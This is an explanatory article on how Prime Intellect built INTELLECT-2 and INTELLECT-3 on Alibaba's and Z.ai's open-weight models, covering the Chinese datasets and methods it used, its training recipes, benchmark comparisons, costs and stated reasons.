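# Prime Intellect's use of Chinese open-weight base models for INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

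## Which Chinese models did Prime Intellect build on, and what else did it take from Chinese laboratories?

Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company founded by Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann, trains open AI models and sells other companies the computing power and software to train their own. Rowe (2024) reported in *Fortune* that the founders first planned to pool surplus computing power from around the world so that researchers could build open models together. The company has since grown to over 6,000 customers and raised a new funding round of $130 million, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). It built two of its models on ones that Chinese companies had trained and published. INTELLECT-2 (May 2025) starts from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and INTELLECT-3 (November 2025) starts from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air-Base.

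### How a language model gets made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts those numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the model learns to make these predictions on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The pretrained model can continue a text, but it is not much good at doing what a user asks.

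Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Another model often writes those answers, and training on its output is called distillation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For maths and code, the score can come from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known one or running a unit test (a short program that tests whether other code works). This is called RL with verifiable rewards, and it is a large part of how "reasoning models" learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

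An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and modify, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it has two parameter counts, total and active. "Base model" here means the model from which further training starts. Many people reserve the term for models that have only had pretraining, which would exclude QwQ-32B.

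Before building on Chinese models, Prime Intellect pretrained one of its own from scratch. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe training this 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 112 NVIDIA H100 chips at a time across three continents. They published the pretraining data along with the weights, which neither Alibaba nor Z.ai did for the models below.

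So the company knew how to pretrain, but had done so at a much smaller scale. *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025) reports 23 trillion training tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training computation is proportional to active parameters times tokens. If GLM-4.5-Air was trained on as many tokens as the larger GLM-4.5, it took roughly 28 times the computation of INTELLECT-1 (12 billion active parameters times 23 trillion tokens, against 10 billion times 1 trillion).

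### QwQ-32B and GLM-4.5-Air-Base

Qwen, Alibaba's model-building team, released QwQ-32B on 5 March 2025 (Simon Willison, *QwQ-32B*, 2025). The model has 32.5 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. Its open-source Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and VentureBeat notes that companies can use it in paid products.

QwQ-32B was already a finished reasoning model when Prime Intellect downloaded it. Its model card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, lists pretraining, SFT and RL as its training stages and Qwen2.5-32B as its base model. Alibaba (2025) credits RL with "significant improvements" in maths and coding, the two subjects Prime Intellect then trained on. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) found QwQ less stable to train than another model derived from Qwen 2.5, and they suspected that the earlier round of RL was the cause.

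GLM-4.5-Air-Base is a much less finished starting point. Z.ai, which had until recently used the English name Zhipu AI, released the GLM-4.5 family under the MIT licence on 28 July 2025 (Willison, 2025, *GLM-4.5*). The Air model is an MoE with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Each expert layer holds 128 experts and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses. Z.ai states on its model page, *GLM 4.5*, that the licence allows commercial use and "secondary development", which is what Prime Intellect was doing.

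Z.ai published this model in two forms. Air-Base is the pretrained checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), and GLM-4.5-Air is the same model after Z.ai's post-training. In that post-training, Z.ai trained separate specialists for reasoning, agent work and chat, then trained a single model on their outputs. Prime Intellect started from Air-Base and did its own post-training. Few people do this. In a 2026 snapshot of Z.ai's *GLM-4.5* collection, Air-Base had 448 recent downloads, compared with about 446,000 for GLM-4.5-Air.

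Air-Base may not be strictly "pretrained only". Between pretraining and post-training, Z.ai ran a phase it calls mid-training, which included synthetic worked reasoning and records of agents using tools. The GLM-4.5 Team tested the larger base model as it stood at the end of pretraining, with no instruction data in its training, but did not specify whether the published Air-Base weights stop at the same point. If the published weights include mid-training, Air-Base had already been taught some reasoning, though far less than QwQ.

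The model Prime Intellect started from for INTELLECT-2 could already reason at length. But Prime Intellect had to teach INTELLECT-3 most of that ability itself, largely by training it on text generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from a third Chinese company.

### What else was available

Prime Intellect had non-Chinese options at both dates. By the time INTELLECT-2 came out, anyone could download Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Mistral's Small 3 (24 billion) or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 (32 billion). Each had a pretrained-only version, but none was a reasoning model like QwQ. NVIDIA had an open-weight reasoning model, the 49-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron Super, made from one of Meta's Llama models.

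The case of INTELLECT-3 is less clear. OpenAI's promised open-weight model was late when GLM-4.5 appeared. On 30 July, Willison (2025) listed that month's Chinese releases and wondered whether OpenAI was holding its model back so that it could beat them. OpenAI released the model on 5 August as gpt-oss-120b, which is close to GLM-4.5-Air in total size. However, it published only the post-trained version, which is an awkward starting point for anyone who wants to do their own post-training.

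However, an American pretrained-only model of about the right size did exist. Meta had published pretrained-only versions of its Llama 4 models in April, including Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters (17 billion active) and is close in size to GLM-4.5-Air. Meta's licence carries conditions that the MIT licence does not, such as requiring a derived model's name to begin with "Llama". Z.ai's own tests also make Meta's pretraining hard to dismiss. The GLM-4.5 Team compared its 355-billion-parameter base model with the base version of Llama 4 Maverick, Scout's 400-billion-parameter sibling. Maverick did better on both maths tests (63.3 against 61.0 on the MATH benchmark) and worse on both coding tests (65.5 against 78.1 on EvalPlus). The comparison included neither Scout nor Air, so it doesn't show which was the better base at their size.

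### The other Chinese inputs

The weights are the most visible of many Chinese contributions. The table draws on the two technical reports, the second of which is *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), and on Prime Intellect's launch post, *INTELLECT-2*.

| Used for | Input | Maker | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | GRPO | DeepSeek | RL algorithm that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same problem |
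| INTELLECT-2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek, from a Qwen model | Difficulty filter: eight tries at each problem, keeping only those with a solve rate of 75% or lower |
| INTELLECT-3 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | Source of worked reasoning for SFT |
| INTELLECT-3 | AM-DeepSeek-R1-0528-Distilled | a-m-team, at the property firm Beike | Chat and instruction-following examples for SFT |
| INTELLECT-3 | Qwen3-4B, two versions | Alibaba | Difficulty ratings for maths, code, science and logic problems |
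| INTELLECT-3 | CompassVerifier-7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Second opinion on maths answers that a rule-based checker marks wrong |
| INTELLECT-3 | DeepDive | Z.ai | Multi-step web research questions, about 1,000 for SFT and 2,200 for RL |
| INTELLECT-3 | Skywork-OR1, DAPO and ORZ-Hard | Skywork; ByteDance with Tsinghua University; StepFun | Maths problems |
| INTELLECT-3 | MegaScience | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Science questions |
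| INTELLECT-3 | SynLogic | MiniMax, with Hong Kong researchers | Logic puzzles and their checkers |
| INTELLECT-3 | IcePop | Ant Group | RL method that ignores tokens whose probability differs too much between the copy in training and the copy producing rollouts |

Some smaller borrowings are not in the table. Senghaas and colleagues drew inspiration for their chat format from the Qwen3 and GLM families, and they tell users to run the model with software components written for Qwen and DeepSeek models. Prime Intellect also chose its optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, to match the base model. Z.ai had used Muon for pretraining, and Prime Intellect kept it, citing research from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that a model pretrained with Muon does best when later training also uses Muon.

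### The American inputs

NVIDIA supplied the cluster of 512 H200 chips used for INTELLECT-3. Most of the underlying software is also American. Both models used FSDP2, a part of PyTorch that splits a model across many chips, and vLLM, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, for generating text quickly. INTELLECT-3 also used torchtitan, PyTorch's code for training large models. NVIDIA was also the source of AceReason-Math, one of INTELLECT-3's four sets of maths problems.

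NVIDIA also supplied most of the SFT data, through its Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v1. Prime Intellect's *Leveraging NVIDIA to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* (2026), a post about the partnership, cites INTELLECT-3's use of Nemotron datasets as an example of joint work on open models.

Although NVIDIA supplied that dataset, it contains reasoning traces (written-out working) from a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. Senghaas and colleagues list about 220 billion tokens of SFT data. Roughly 208 billion come from NVIDIA's dataset and 9 billion from the a-m-team's, which also contains R1 traces. Prime Intellect generated another 2 billion using R1. About 99% of the listed tokens are therefore in datasets that R1 wrote at least in part. Senghaas and colleagues don't say how many tokens R1 itself wrote, so 99% is roughly an upper limit on its share.

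### What "reliance" means here

Weights, training data, graders and methods are separate dependences, and they differ a lot in how hard they would be to replace.

Of everything Prime Intellect took from Chinese laboratories, the methods create the least dependence. GRPO and IcePop are published algorithms that any competent team can reimplement and alter, as Prime Intellect did with GRPO, which would work just as well if DeepSeek closed.

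The models that rate difficulty are nearly as easy to swap. Rating the roughly 71,000 maths, code, science and logic problems for INTELLECT-3 took eight or sixteen tries at each, or around 890,000 attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters. Another small model could repeat that at little cost compared with the main run. CompassVerifier is also a small component with a narrow function, but swapping it would take a bit more care because its verdicts feed into the reward, so any bias in them would directly affect the trained model.

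The DeepSeek traces used as training data are harder to replace. Prime Intellect would need another strong model that shows its full reasoning and whose licence allows training on its outputs, and would then have to pay to generate roughly 200 billion tokens. From August 2025, gpt-oss-120b was a plausible candidate, but switching to it would have meant redoing the SFT stage and everything after it, with no guarantee of equally good results.

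The weights are the hardest to replace, because the alternatives are to find another company's base model of similar quality or to pay for pretraining at many times the scale of INTELLECT-1. For weights, Prime Intellect depends mostly on future releases, since it already has copies of QwQ-32B and GLM-4.5-Air-Base that Alibaba and Z.ai cannot delete. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, it would lose access to their newer models. It was still using new Z.ai weights in October 2026, this time to run a product. Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026), in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, describe how the company's coding agent rewrote its own software in two weeks, using over 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, which Prime Intellect serves itself.

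## What did Prime Intellect's training add to the two models?

Prime Intellect's training barely changed QwQ-32B's benchmark scores, but it improved GLM-4.5-Air-Base much more. INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's finished version of that model at competition maths and coding, but did much worse on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. All the scores below are for 2025 models.

### How Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2

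Prime Intellect wanted to make QwQ better at maths and code, and to let users control the length of its reasoning. Jaghouar and colleagues collected 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 Python programming challenges, all with checkable answers. Each response from the model received a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. A program had to pass every unit test to count as correct, because partial credit might have rewarded the model for memorising the public tests.

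To teach the model to keep to a thinking budget, they added an instruction to each problem that told it how many tokens to think for. In the main run this target was 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 or 10,000 tokens. The full reward was

$$R = c - \alpha\,|T - L|$$

where $c$ is the 1 or 0 for correctness, $T$ is the target length, $L$ is the rollout's actual length in tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. A correct answer that missed its target by 1,000 tokens therefore earned 0.7. One that missed by more than about 3,300 tokens earned less than zero, which is worse than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

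Each round of training then went as follows:

1. Prime Intellect sent the latest weights (62 GB) to volunteers' computers, which took 14 minutes on average.
2. Those computers generated 16 rollouts for each problem. Since anyone could join, Prime Intellect checked that volunteers had used the right weights and had not cut answers short to save effort.
3. Prime Intellect discarded any problem on which all 16 rollouts earned the same reward, since these give the model nothing to learn from. It kept collecting until it had rollouts for 256 usable problems, or 4,096 in total.
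4. A central cluster used them to update the weights, in eight batches of 512.

The volunteers' computers did not wait for the cluster to finish, so they always used weights at least two rounds old. In trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds did no visible harm. Generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as updating the weights, which is why the volunteers were useful.

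The update rule was a modified GRPO. Each rollout has an advantage, $\hat{A}$, equal to its reward minus its group's average reward. The update makes tokens more likely if they appear in above-average rollouts and less likely if they appear in below-average ones. To keep any one update from being too large, GRPO computes the ratio $\rho$ of a token's current probability to its probability at the start of the round, and limits the effect of ratios outside a set range (here 0.8 to 1.2).

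However, standard GRPO does not limit a high ratio when the advantage is negative. If a token in a bad rollout has become 100 times more likely, it can produce an enormous update. Jaghouar and colleagues found that this was a major cause of crashes, and added a second limit, $\delta = 4$. Each token then contributes

$$\min\big(\min(\rho, \delta)\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

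with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. They call this two-sided clipping, and it made training much more stable.

It did not solve the problem entirely. In trial runs the updates kept growing, and after about 150 steps the model's outputs became more random, and collapse soon followed. Limiting the overall size of each update delayed this. QwQ became unstable earlier than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had made from the same Qwen 2.5 base by SFT on R1's answers. If QwQ's earlier RL was the cause, as Jaghouar and colleagues suspect, models may get harder to train stably with each further round of RL, and a finished reasoning model would be a worse starting point than you would expect from its scores. The evidence is weak, because it compares only two models, which also differ in their SFT data.

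### INTELLECT-2 scored about the same as QwQ

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming contests) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

These differences are tiny. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points in a single pass. The gain on AIME 2024 equals two-thirds of a problem, and the gain on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, equals one question.

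Averaging over several passes makes a score more precise, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how many they used, only that they kept the default settings of a testing package called Evalchemy. A single pass over 30 problems would give a multiple of 3.3, and the scores are not multiples of 3.3, so there was more than one pass. If both models had the same number, it was at least 17, because fewer could not produce a gap as small as 0.1 points. Even with 17 passes, randomness in the model's answers alone could give each AIME 2024 score a standard error of almost 2 points. More passes would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 30 problems.

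Jaghouar and colleagues told INTELLECT-2 to think for 10,000 tokens but gave QwQ its default prompt, so some of the difference might come from the instruction rather than the training.

The model did improve at its training tasks, where rewards rose significantly, but the improvement didn't carry over much to other problems. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this to QwQ's earlier RL, which left less for a further round to add. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) gives the same explanation and suggests that larger gains would need better training tasks or a better base, such as Alibaba's newer Qwen3. This seems somewhat plausible, but the experiments lasted only two weeks, so it's hard to know how much a longer run would have gained. The drop on IFEval probably comes from training only on maths and code.

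INTELLECT-2 also failed to learn to keep to its thinking budget. The length penalties fell, but much more slowly than in trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Jaghouar and colleagues think the runs were too short, and are unsure whether a larger $\alpha$ would have helped. The project did show that RL on a 32-billion-parameter model can work with rollouts from strangers' computers, but the resulting model is roughly equivalent to QwQ-32B.

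### How Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3

INTELLECT-3 started from a less finished model than INTELLECT-2 did, so it needed more training. Senghaas and colleagues trained it in two stages of SFT, followed by RL. Including trial runs, the training took two months on their cluster of 512 chips.

The first stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught general reasoning and chat. It used six datasets, mostly of reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528, with a listed total of 217 billion tokens: 78.1 billion for maths, 94.3 billion for code, 32 billion for science, 3.8 billion for tool use, and 8.8 billion for chat and instruction following. The second stage taught the model to use tools and to work over longer texts (up to 98,000 tokens, up from 65,000). It added 3.3 billion tokens from three more datasets, including examples of fixing software and calling tools.

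The listed total of 220 billion tokens is probably much too high. Senghaas and colleagues made one pass through the first-stage data at about 33 million tokens per step, and their plot of the run ends at around 1,400 steps, which comes to only 46 billion tokens. The science figures also imply an average of over 100,000 tokens per example, although the limit in this stage was about 65,000. Perhaps the table counts characters, since a token of English text averages about four characters. If so, the DeepSeek traces would total roughly 45 billion tokens instead of 200 billion, which would make them easier to replace.

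The base model also affected how Prime Intellect trained. The company kept Muon, the optimizer Z.ai had used in pretraining, and this required extra engineering. Adam, a more common optimizer, adjusts each weight separately, so it works well when a model is split across many chips. Muon needs the updates for a whole matrix of weights at once, and no single chip had them all. At first the chips took turns gathering the pieces, but this congested the network, so Prime Intellect switched to an open-source method in which all the chips exchange pieces at the same time.

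Each RL step for INTELLECT-3 used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, as for INTELLECT-2. But INTELLECT-3's chips were all in one cluster of 60 machines with eight chips each. Of these machines, 44 generated rollouts and 16 updated the weights. A step took about 25 minutes, and the published curves cover roughly 600 steps, so the RL run lasted around ten days.

The two groups of machines run different software, and they can assign quite different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. Senghaas and colleagues found that this could crash a run after several days. Their solution was IcePop, which Ant Group had developed for MoE models, so the base's design may have influenced this choice too. For each token, let $k$ be its probability in the copy being trained, divided by its probability in the copy that generated the rollout. Training then maximises the average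 over all tokens of $M(k)\,\hat{A}$, where

$$M(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } 0.5 \le k \le 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and $\hat{A}$ is again the rollout's reward minus its group's average. Suppose four of 16 rollouts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each token in a correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each token in an incorrect one has −0.25. A token with $k = 6$ has no effect in either case. (INTELLECT-2's $\delta$ would have kept such a token in a bad rollout but treated its ratio as 4.) Senghaas and colleagues also threw out a whole rollout if $k$ fell below 0.00001 for any of its tokens.

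### INTELLECT-3 against Z.ai's version

The most useful comparison is with GLM-4.5-Air, which Z.ai made from the same base. The table gives scores from Senghaas and colleagues. "During RL" is the approximate range of the scores they plotted as RL went on.

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | During RL | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.6 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.6 | 86–91 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 83.2 |
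| AIME 2025 | 82.0 | 85–88 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 90.3 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 61.5 | 66–72 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 72–77 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| HLE (expert questions in many subjects) | 13.3 | 11–14 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 13.3* | 15.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge) | 73.9 | not plotted | 81.9 | 83.5* | 83.1 | 75.3 |

*Taken from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

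INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air on all six tests. Its AIME leads, averaged over 32 passes, are nearly two problems out of 30. Its LiveCodeBench lead is about 35 problems out of 454, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Its GPQA lead is only about two questions.

Both models come from the same pretraining, so the differences between them should mostly reflect how each company trained them afterwards. On these tests, Prime Intellect's training produced better results than Z.ai's.

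But it gives almost no information about how much of INTELLECT-3's ability came from the base. To find out, Prime Intellect would have had to apply the same recipe to another company's base, such as Llama 4 Scout, and compare the results. It published no such experiment. Both post-training recipes gave the base most of what it needed to reach their AIME scores of 90.8 and 84.6, so the higher score can't be split into 6 points from Prime Intellect and 85 from Z.ai. The base may still have been important, since Prime Intellect's recipe might have done much worse on a weaker one.

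The larger models kept an advantage on knowledge benchmarks. GLM-4.5, which has over three times as many parameters as INTELLECT-3, did better than it on GPQA and MMLU-Pro and marginally better on HLE. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the main source of INTELLECT-3's SFT data, did better on GPQA and HLE. GLM-4.6, Z.ai's next model, was ahead on everything except HLE. Senghaas and colleagues say that INTELLECT-3 matches GLM-4.6 on AIME, though it was 1.2 and 2.3 points behind on the two AIME tests. They also say that INTELLECT-3 beats other open models of its size "across the board", but in their table OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench (69.9 against 69.3).

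### How much came from imitation and how much from RL?

RL started from the SFT model, so the bottom of each range in the "During RL" column is a rough lower limit on what SFT achieved by itself.

SFT was enough to overtake GLM-4.5-Air on maths and code. On AIME 2025, INTELLECT-3 scored at least about 85 before any RL and 88.0 after it, compared with 82.0 for GLM-4.5-Air. So RL contributed at most about 3 points of the 6-point lead, and the rest came from SFT, mostly on DeepSeek's traces. On LiveCodeBench, SFT accounts for at least 4 or 5 points of the 7.8-point lead. RL may have added more on AIME 2024, up to 5 points.

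The GPQA result is harder to interpret because the finished model's score of 74.4 is in the middle of the range, so RL may have added a couple of points or nothing. On HLE, the model may have scored lower than GLM-4.5-Air after SFT, in which case RL made up the difference.

Longer RL training would probably have produced larger gains than these estimates show, since Senghaas and colleagues reported that rewards and test scores were still rising when they released the model. The estimates also exclude the largest gain, from the raw base model to the model after SFT, because Prime Intellect published no scores for the base model on these tests.

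### Independent tests, and the agentic gap

Senghaas and colleagues say that INTELLECT-3 surpassed much larger models on "reasoning and agentic benchmarks", but none of the six tests in their table is agentic. Artificial Analysis ran some agentic tests, and the scores below are its results for both models, as reprinted in *Prime Intellect* and *Z.ai*, two pages in Design for Online's directory of AI models. Another directory page, LLMBase's *Prime Intellect Models*, has the same figures for INTELLECT-3, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-4.5-Air* confirms most of those for Z.ai's model.

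| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.7 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 77.7 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 30.6 | 39.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| HLE | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.6 | 34.0 |
| Long-context reasoning | 43.7 | 32.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (working in a command line) | 20.5 | 9.1 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 46.5 | 26.6 |
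| Overall index | 23.2 | 22.2 |

The gains in maths and coding remain, and are slightly larger than Prime Intellect measured, but the 8-point lead on MMLU-Pro mostly disappears. That lead was already doubtful because Senghaas and colleagues measured GLM-4.5-Air's score of 73.9 themselves but took the 83.5 for the larger GLM-4.5 from Artificial Analysis, which puts the two models only 2 points apart. Prime Intellect's test accepted an answer only if the model put the right letter in a box, so GLM-4.5-Air may have lost points for formatting.

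Different testers' scores for the same model often differ by more than the gaps between the models being compared. Senghaas and colleagues gave the larger GLM-4.5 a score of 83.3 on AIME 2025, whereas Artificial Analysis gave it 73.7, according to Design for Online's *Z.ai* page for that model. Dataconomy lists a score of 89.4 for GLM-4.5-Air on AIME 2024, apparently Z.ai's own figure. Using that score would cut INTELLECT-3's lead from 6.2 points to 1.4. It's safer to compare models within one tester's results. On AIME 2025, both testers put INTELLECT-3 ahead of GLM-4.5-Air by 6 or 7 points.

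INTELLECT-3 did much worse than GLM-4.5-Air on agentic work, scoring less than half as high on Terminal-Bench Hard and not much more than half as high on τ²-Bench. It was also well behind on reasoning over long texts. GLM-4.5-Air scored slightly higher on the overall index, so whether Prime Intellect's recipe was better than Z.ai's depends on what the model is used for.

The training data probably explains much of this gap. The datasets specifically for tool use and software engineering make up only about 2% of the listed SFT tokens. In RL, Prime Intellect used about 71,000 maths, code, science and logic problems but only 2,200 web research questions, plus an unstated number of software engineering tasks. Z.ai had trained a separate specialist model for agent work and transferred its skills to the final model. The testing setup could also account for some of the gap. INTELLECT-3 needs specific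 software to interpret its tool calls, and a host that used the wrong software would lower its scores.

When it released INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect said it was continuing to train the model with more emphasis on agentic tasks. *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025) describes the resulting version, which had additional RL on maths, coding, software engineering and agentic tasks. The model card has no benchmark scores, so it's unclear how much of the gap the extra training closed.

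## How has Prime Intellect justified starting from these models?

Prime Intellect has given several reasons for starting from a model that another company pretrained, but very few for choosing Chinese ones. It doesn't appear to have published any explanation for choosing GLM-4.5-Air-Base. Its only explanation for choosing QwQ-32B is a phrase from Jaghouar and colleagues, who call it "the state of the art reasoning model in the 32B parameter range".

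### What the choices suggest

Jaghouar and colleagues probably chose QwQ mainly for its high starting score, even though it was harder to train. They also tried training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was more stable but scored about 7 points lower on AIME 2024 (69.9 against 76.6).

The project's aims also called for a strong starting point. Weisser described INTELLECT-2 as a proof of concept, according to an interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025). He wanted to show that Prime Intellect could check work from untrusted computers, do RL with little communication between them, and keep going when some dropped out. He also wanted to show that this approach could improve the best open models cheaply and repeatedly, which requires starting from one of them.

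There is less evidence of Prime Intellect's reasons for choosing INTELLECT-3's base. In the same interview, Weisser called Meta's Llama 4 launch disappointing as an attempt to close the gap with Qwen and DeepSeek. Llama 4 Scout was the American base closest in size to GLM-4.5-Air, so he may have ruled it out on quality. But he said this six months before INTELLECT-3 came out, and he wasn't discussing which base to use. GLM-4.5-Air-Base also suited the project because it had a permissive licence and hadn't been post-trained. Prime Intellect hasn't said whether any of this determined its choice.

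### RL on scattered computers

Prime Intellect's oldest argument follows from its original plan to pool computing power from around the world. In pretraining, chips have to exchange updates constantly, so slow connections slow down training. Jaghouar and colleagues note that the DiLoCo method can cut this communication by up to a hundredfold, but that communication becomes the limiting factor again as models grow.

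Most of the work in RL is generating rollouts, which a computer can do by itself using slightly old weights. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to rise because a model fails more often on harder tasks, so it has to make more attempts to get each one that is useful for training.

This is a good reason for a company with scattered computers to do RL and get its pretrained model from someone else. But Prime Intellect didn't use scattered computers for INTELLECT-3. In October 2025, *This Startup Wants to Spark a US DeepSeek Moment* reported that the company was training the model with "a new kind of distributed reinforcement learning". Weisser said it would show a way to build competitive open models on varied hardware in different places. Two months later, Senghaas and colleagues reported doing both SFT and RL on one cluster of 512 H200 chips.

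GLM-4.5-Air's larger size may explain the change. Sending out QwQ's 62 GB of weights took 14 minutes. At the same speed, sending GLM-4.5-Air's roughly 212 GB (at two bytes per parameter) would take about 48 minutes, nearly as long as two of INTELLECT-3's training steps. That delay might have been tolerable, since Senghaas and colleagues accepted rollouts that spanned up to eight versions of the weights. But each volunteer would have needed at least three 80 GB chips just to hold the model.

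Using computers in scattered locations would not have helped much with SFT either, because it requires the same constant exchange of updates as pretraining. For INTELLECT-3, then, the argument depends on whether a small company can afford post-training.

### How much cheaper was it than pretraining?

INTELLECT-2 cost about $100,000 in computing, according to TBPN Digest. In a December 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest, Weisser said a company could post-train a model for its own field for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

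INTELLECT-3 probably cost more than that. Running 512 chips for 60 days uses at most 737,000 chip-hours. That would cost about $1.5 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, near the low end of 2025 rental prices for H200s, or $2.6 million at $3.50.

The $150,000 cost that has circulated for INTELLECT-3 is too low unless Prime Intellect had a large discount or the figure covers only part of the work. Over the full two months, it works out to 20 cents per chip-hour. The final RL run alone used about 120,000 chip-hours (480 chips for roughly 600 steps of 25 minutes each), which would have cost $240,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

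To compare this with pretraining, a standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The table applies it to the first and larger stage of INTELLECT-3's SFT, once with the listed token count and once with the lower count that the number of training steps implies. It also includes Trinity Large, a model that Prime Intellect later helped the American company Arcee to pretrain. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give its size and token count.

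| Training | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Compared with GLM-4.5-Air's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, pretraining | 12 billion | 23 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| INTELLECT-3, first SFT stage (listed tokens) | 12 billion | 217 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.9% |
| INTELLECT-3, first SFT stage (from step count) | 12 billion | 46 billion | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 0.2% |
| Trinity Large, pretraining | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 80% |

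The first row again uses *GLM-4.5*'s token count for the larger model.

Either way, the first SFT stage took less than 1% as much computation as pretraining. The formula leaves out RL, which uses most of its computation to generate text.

The gap is much smaller in chip-hours. If an H200 sustains 300 to 400 trillion operations per second (30–40% of its theoretical maximum), pretraining GLM-4.5-Air would take 1.2 to 1.5 million chip-hours. That is about twice the cluster time available for INTELLECT-3, and trial runs probably used most of that time. At $2 per chip-hour, the pretraining would cost $2.3 million to $3.1 million.

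The true cost of matching Z.ai's base would be higher, because this figure leaves out failed runs, staff, and the work of collecting and filtering trillions of tokens. Prime Intellect would also have had to pay for post-training. Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* puts the company's total funding at just over $150 million after that round, so it had raised roughly $20 million before. Pretraining a base like Air in 2025 would have been possible but very risky. The cost argument is therefore fairly convincing, although it would have justified starting from Llama 4 Scout just as well.

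### The software as the product

Prime Intellect makes its money from computing power and training tools, and its annualised revenue was over $100 million by July 2026. In the funding announcement published by Intel Capital, the company describes training its own models as a way to validate the tools it sells. Senghaas and colleagues hope their software will become "a common foundation" for other people's reasoning models. If INTELLECT-3 is mainly a demonstration, it makes sense to use whichever free base gives the best results.

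The software includes prime-rl, which runs the training, Verifiers, a library for building environments, and the Environments Hub, a public collection of environments. Each environment combines a set of tasks, any tools the model can use, and a way to score its attempts. Since the environments are separate from the training code, people can reuse them with other models, and prime-rl works with any model in Hugging Face's standard format.

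There is some evidence that this works on other bases. Prime Intellect's *Post-Training Nemotron 3 on Lab* describes how Ramp, a financial software company, used the hosted version to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to search spreadsheets. The trained model got 66.25% of answers exactly right, compared with 61.88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It gained 10 points over its starting score within hours of RL.

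That is another Chinese base, though. Prime Intellect also says that its reasoning environments "transfer cleanly" to models built like NVIDIA's Nemotron, but the results it gives there come from INTELLECT-3.1 and similar open models. Similar gains from the same recipe on an American base would be more convincing.

### Is pretraining still the hard part?

In June 2026, Prime Intellect (2026) wrote that "the hard part isn't pretraining anymore" but turning a capable base into an agent that reliably gets work done. Weisser had made a similar point in October 2025, calling RL environments "the bottleneck to really scaling capabilities".

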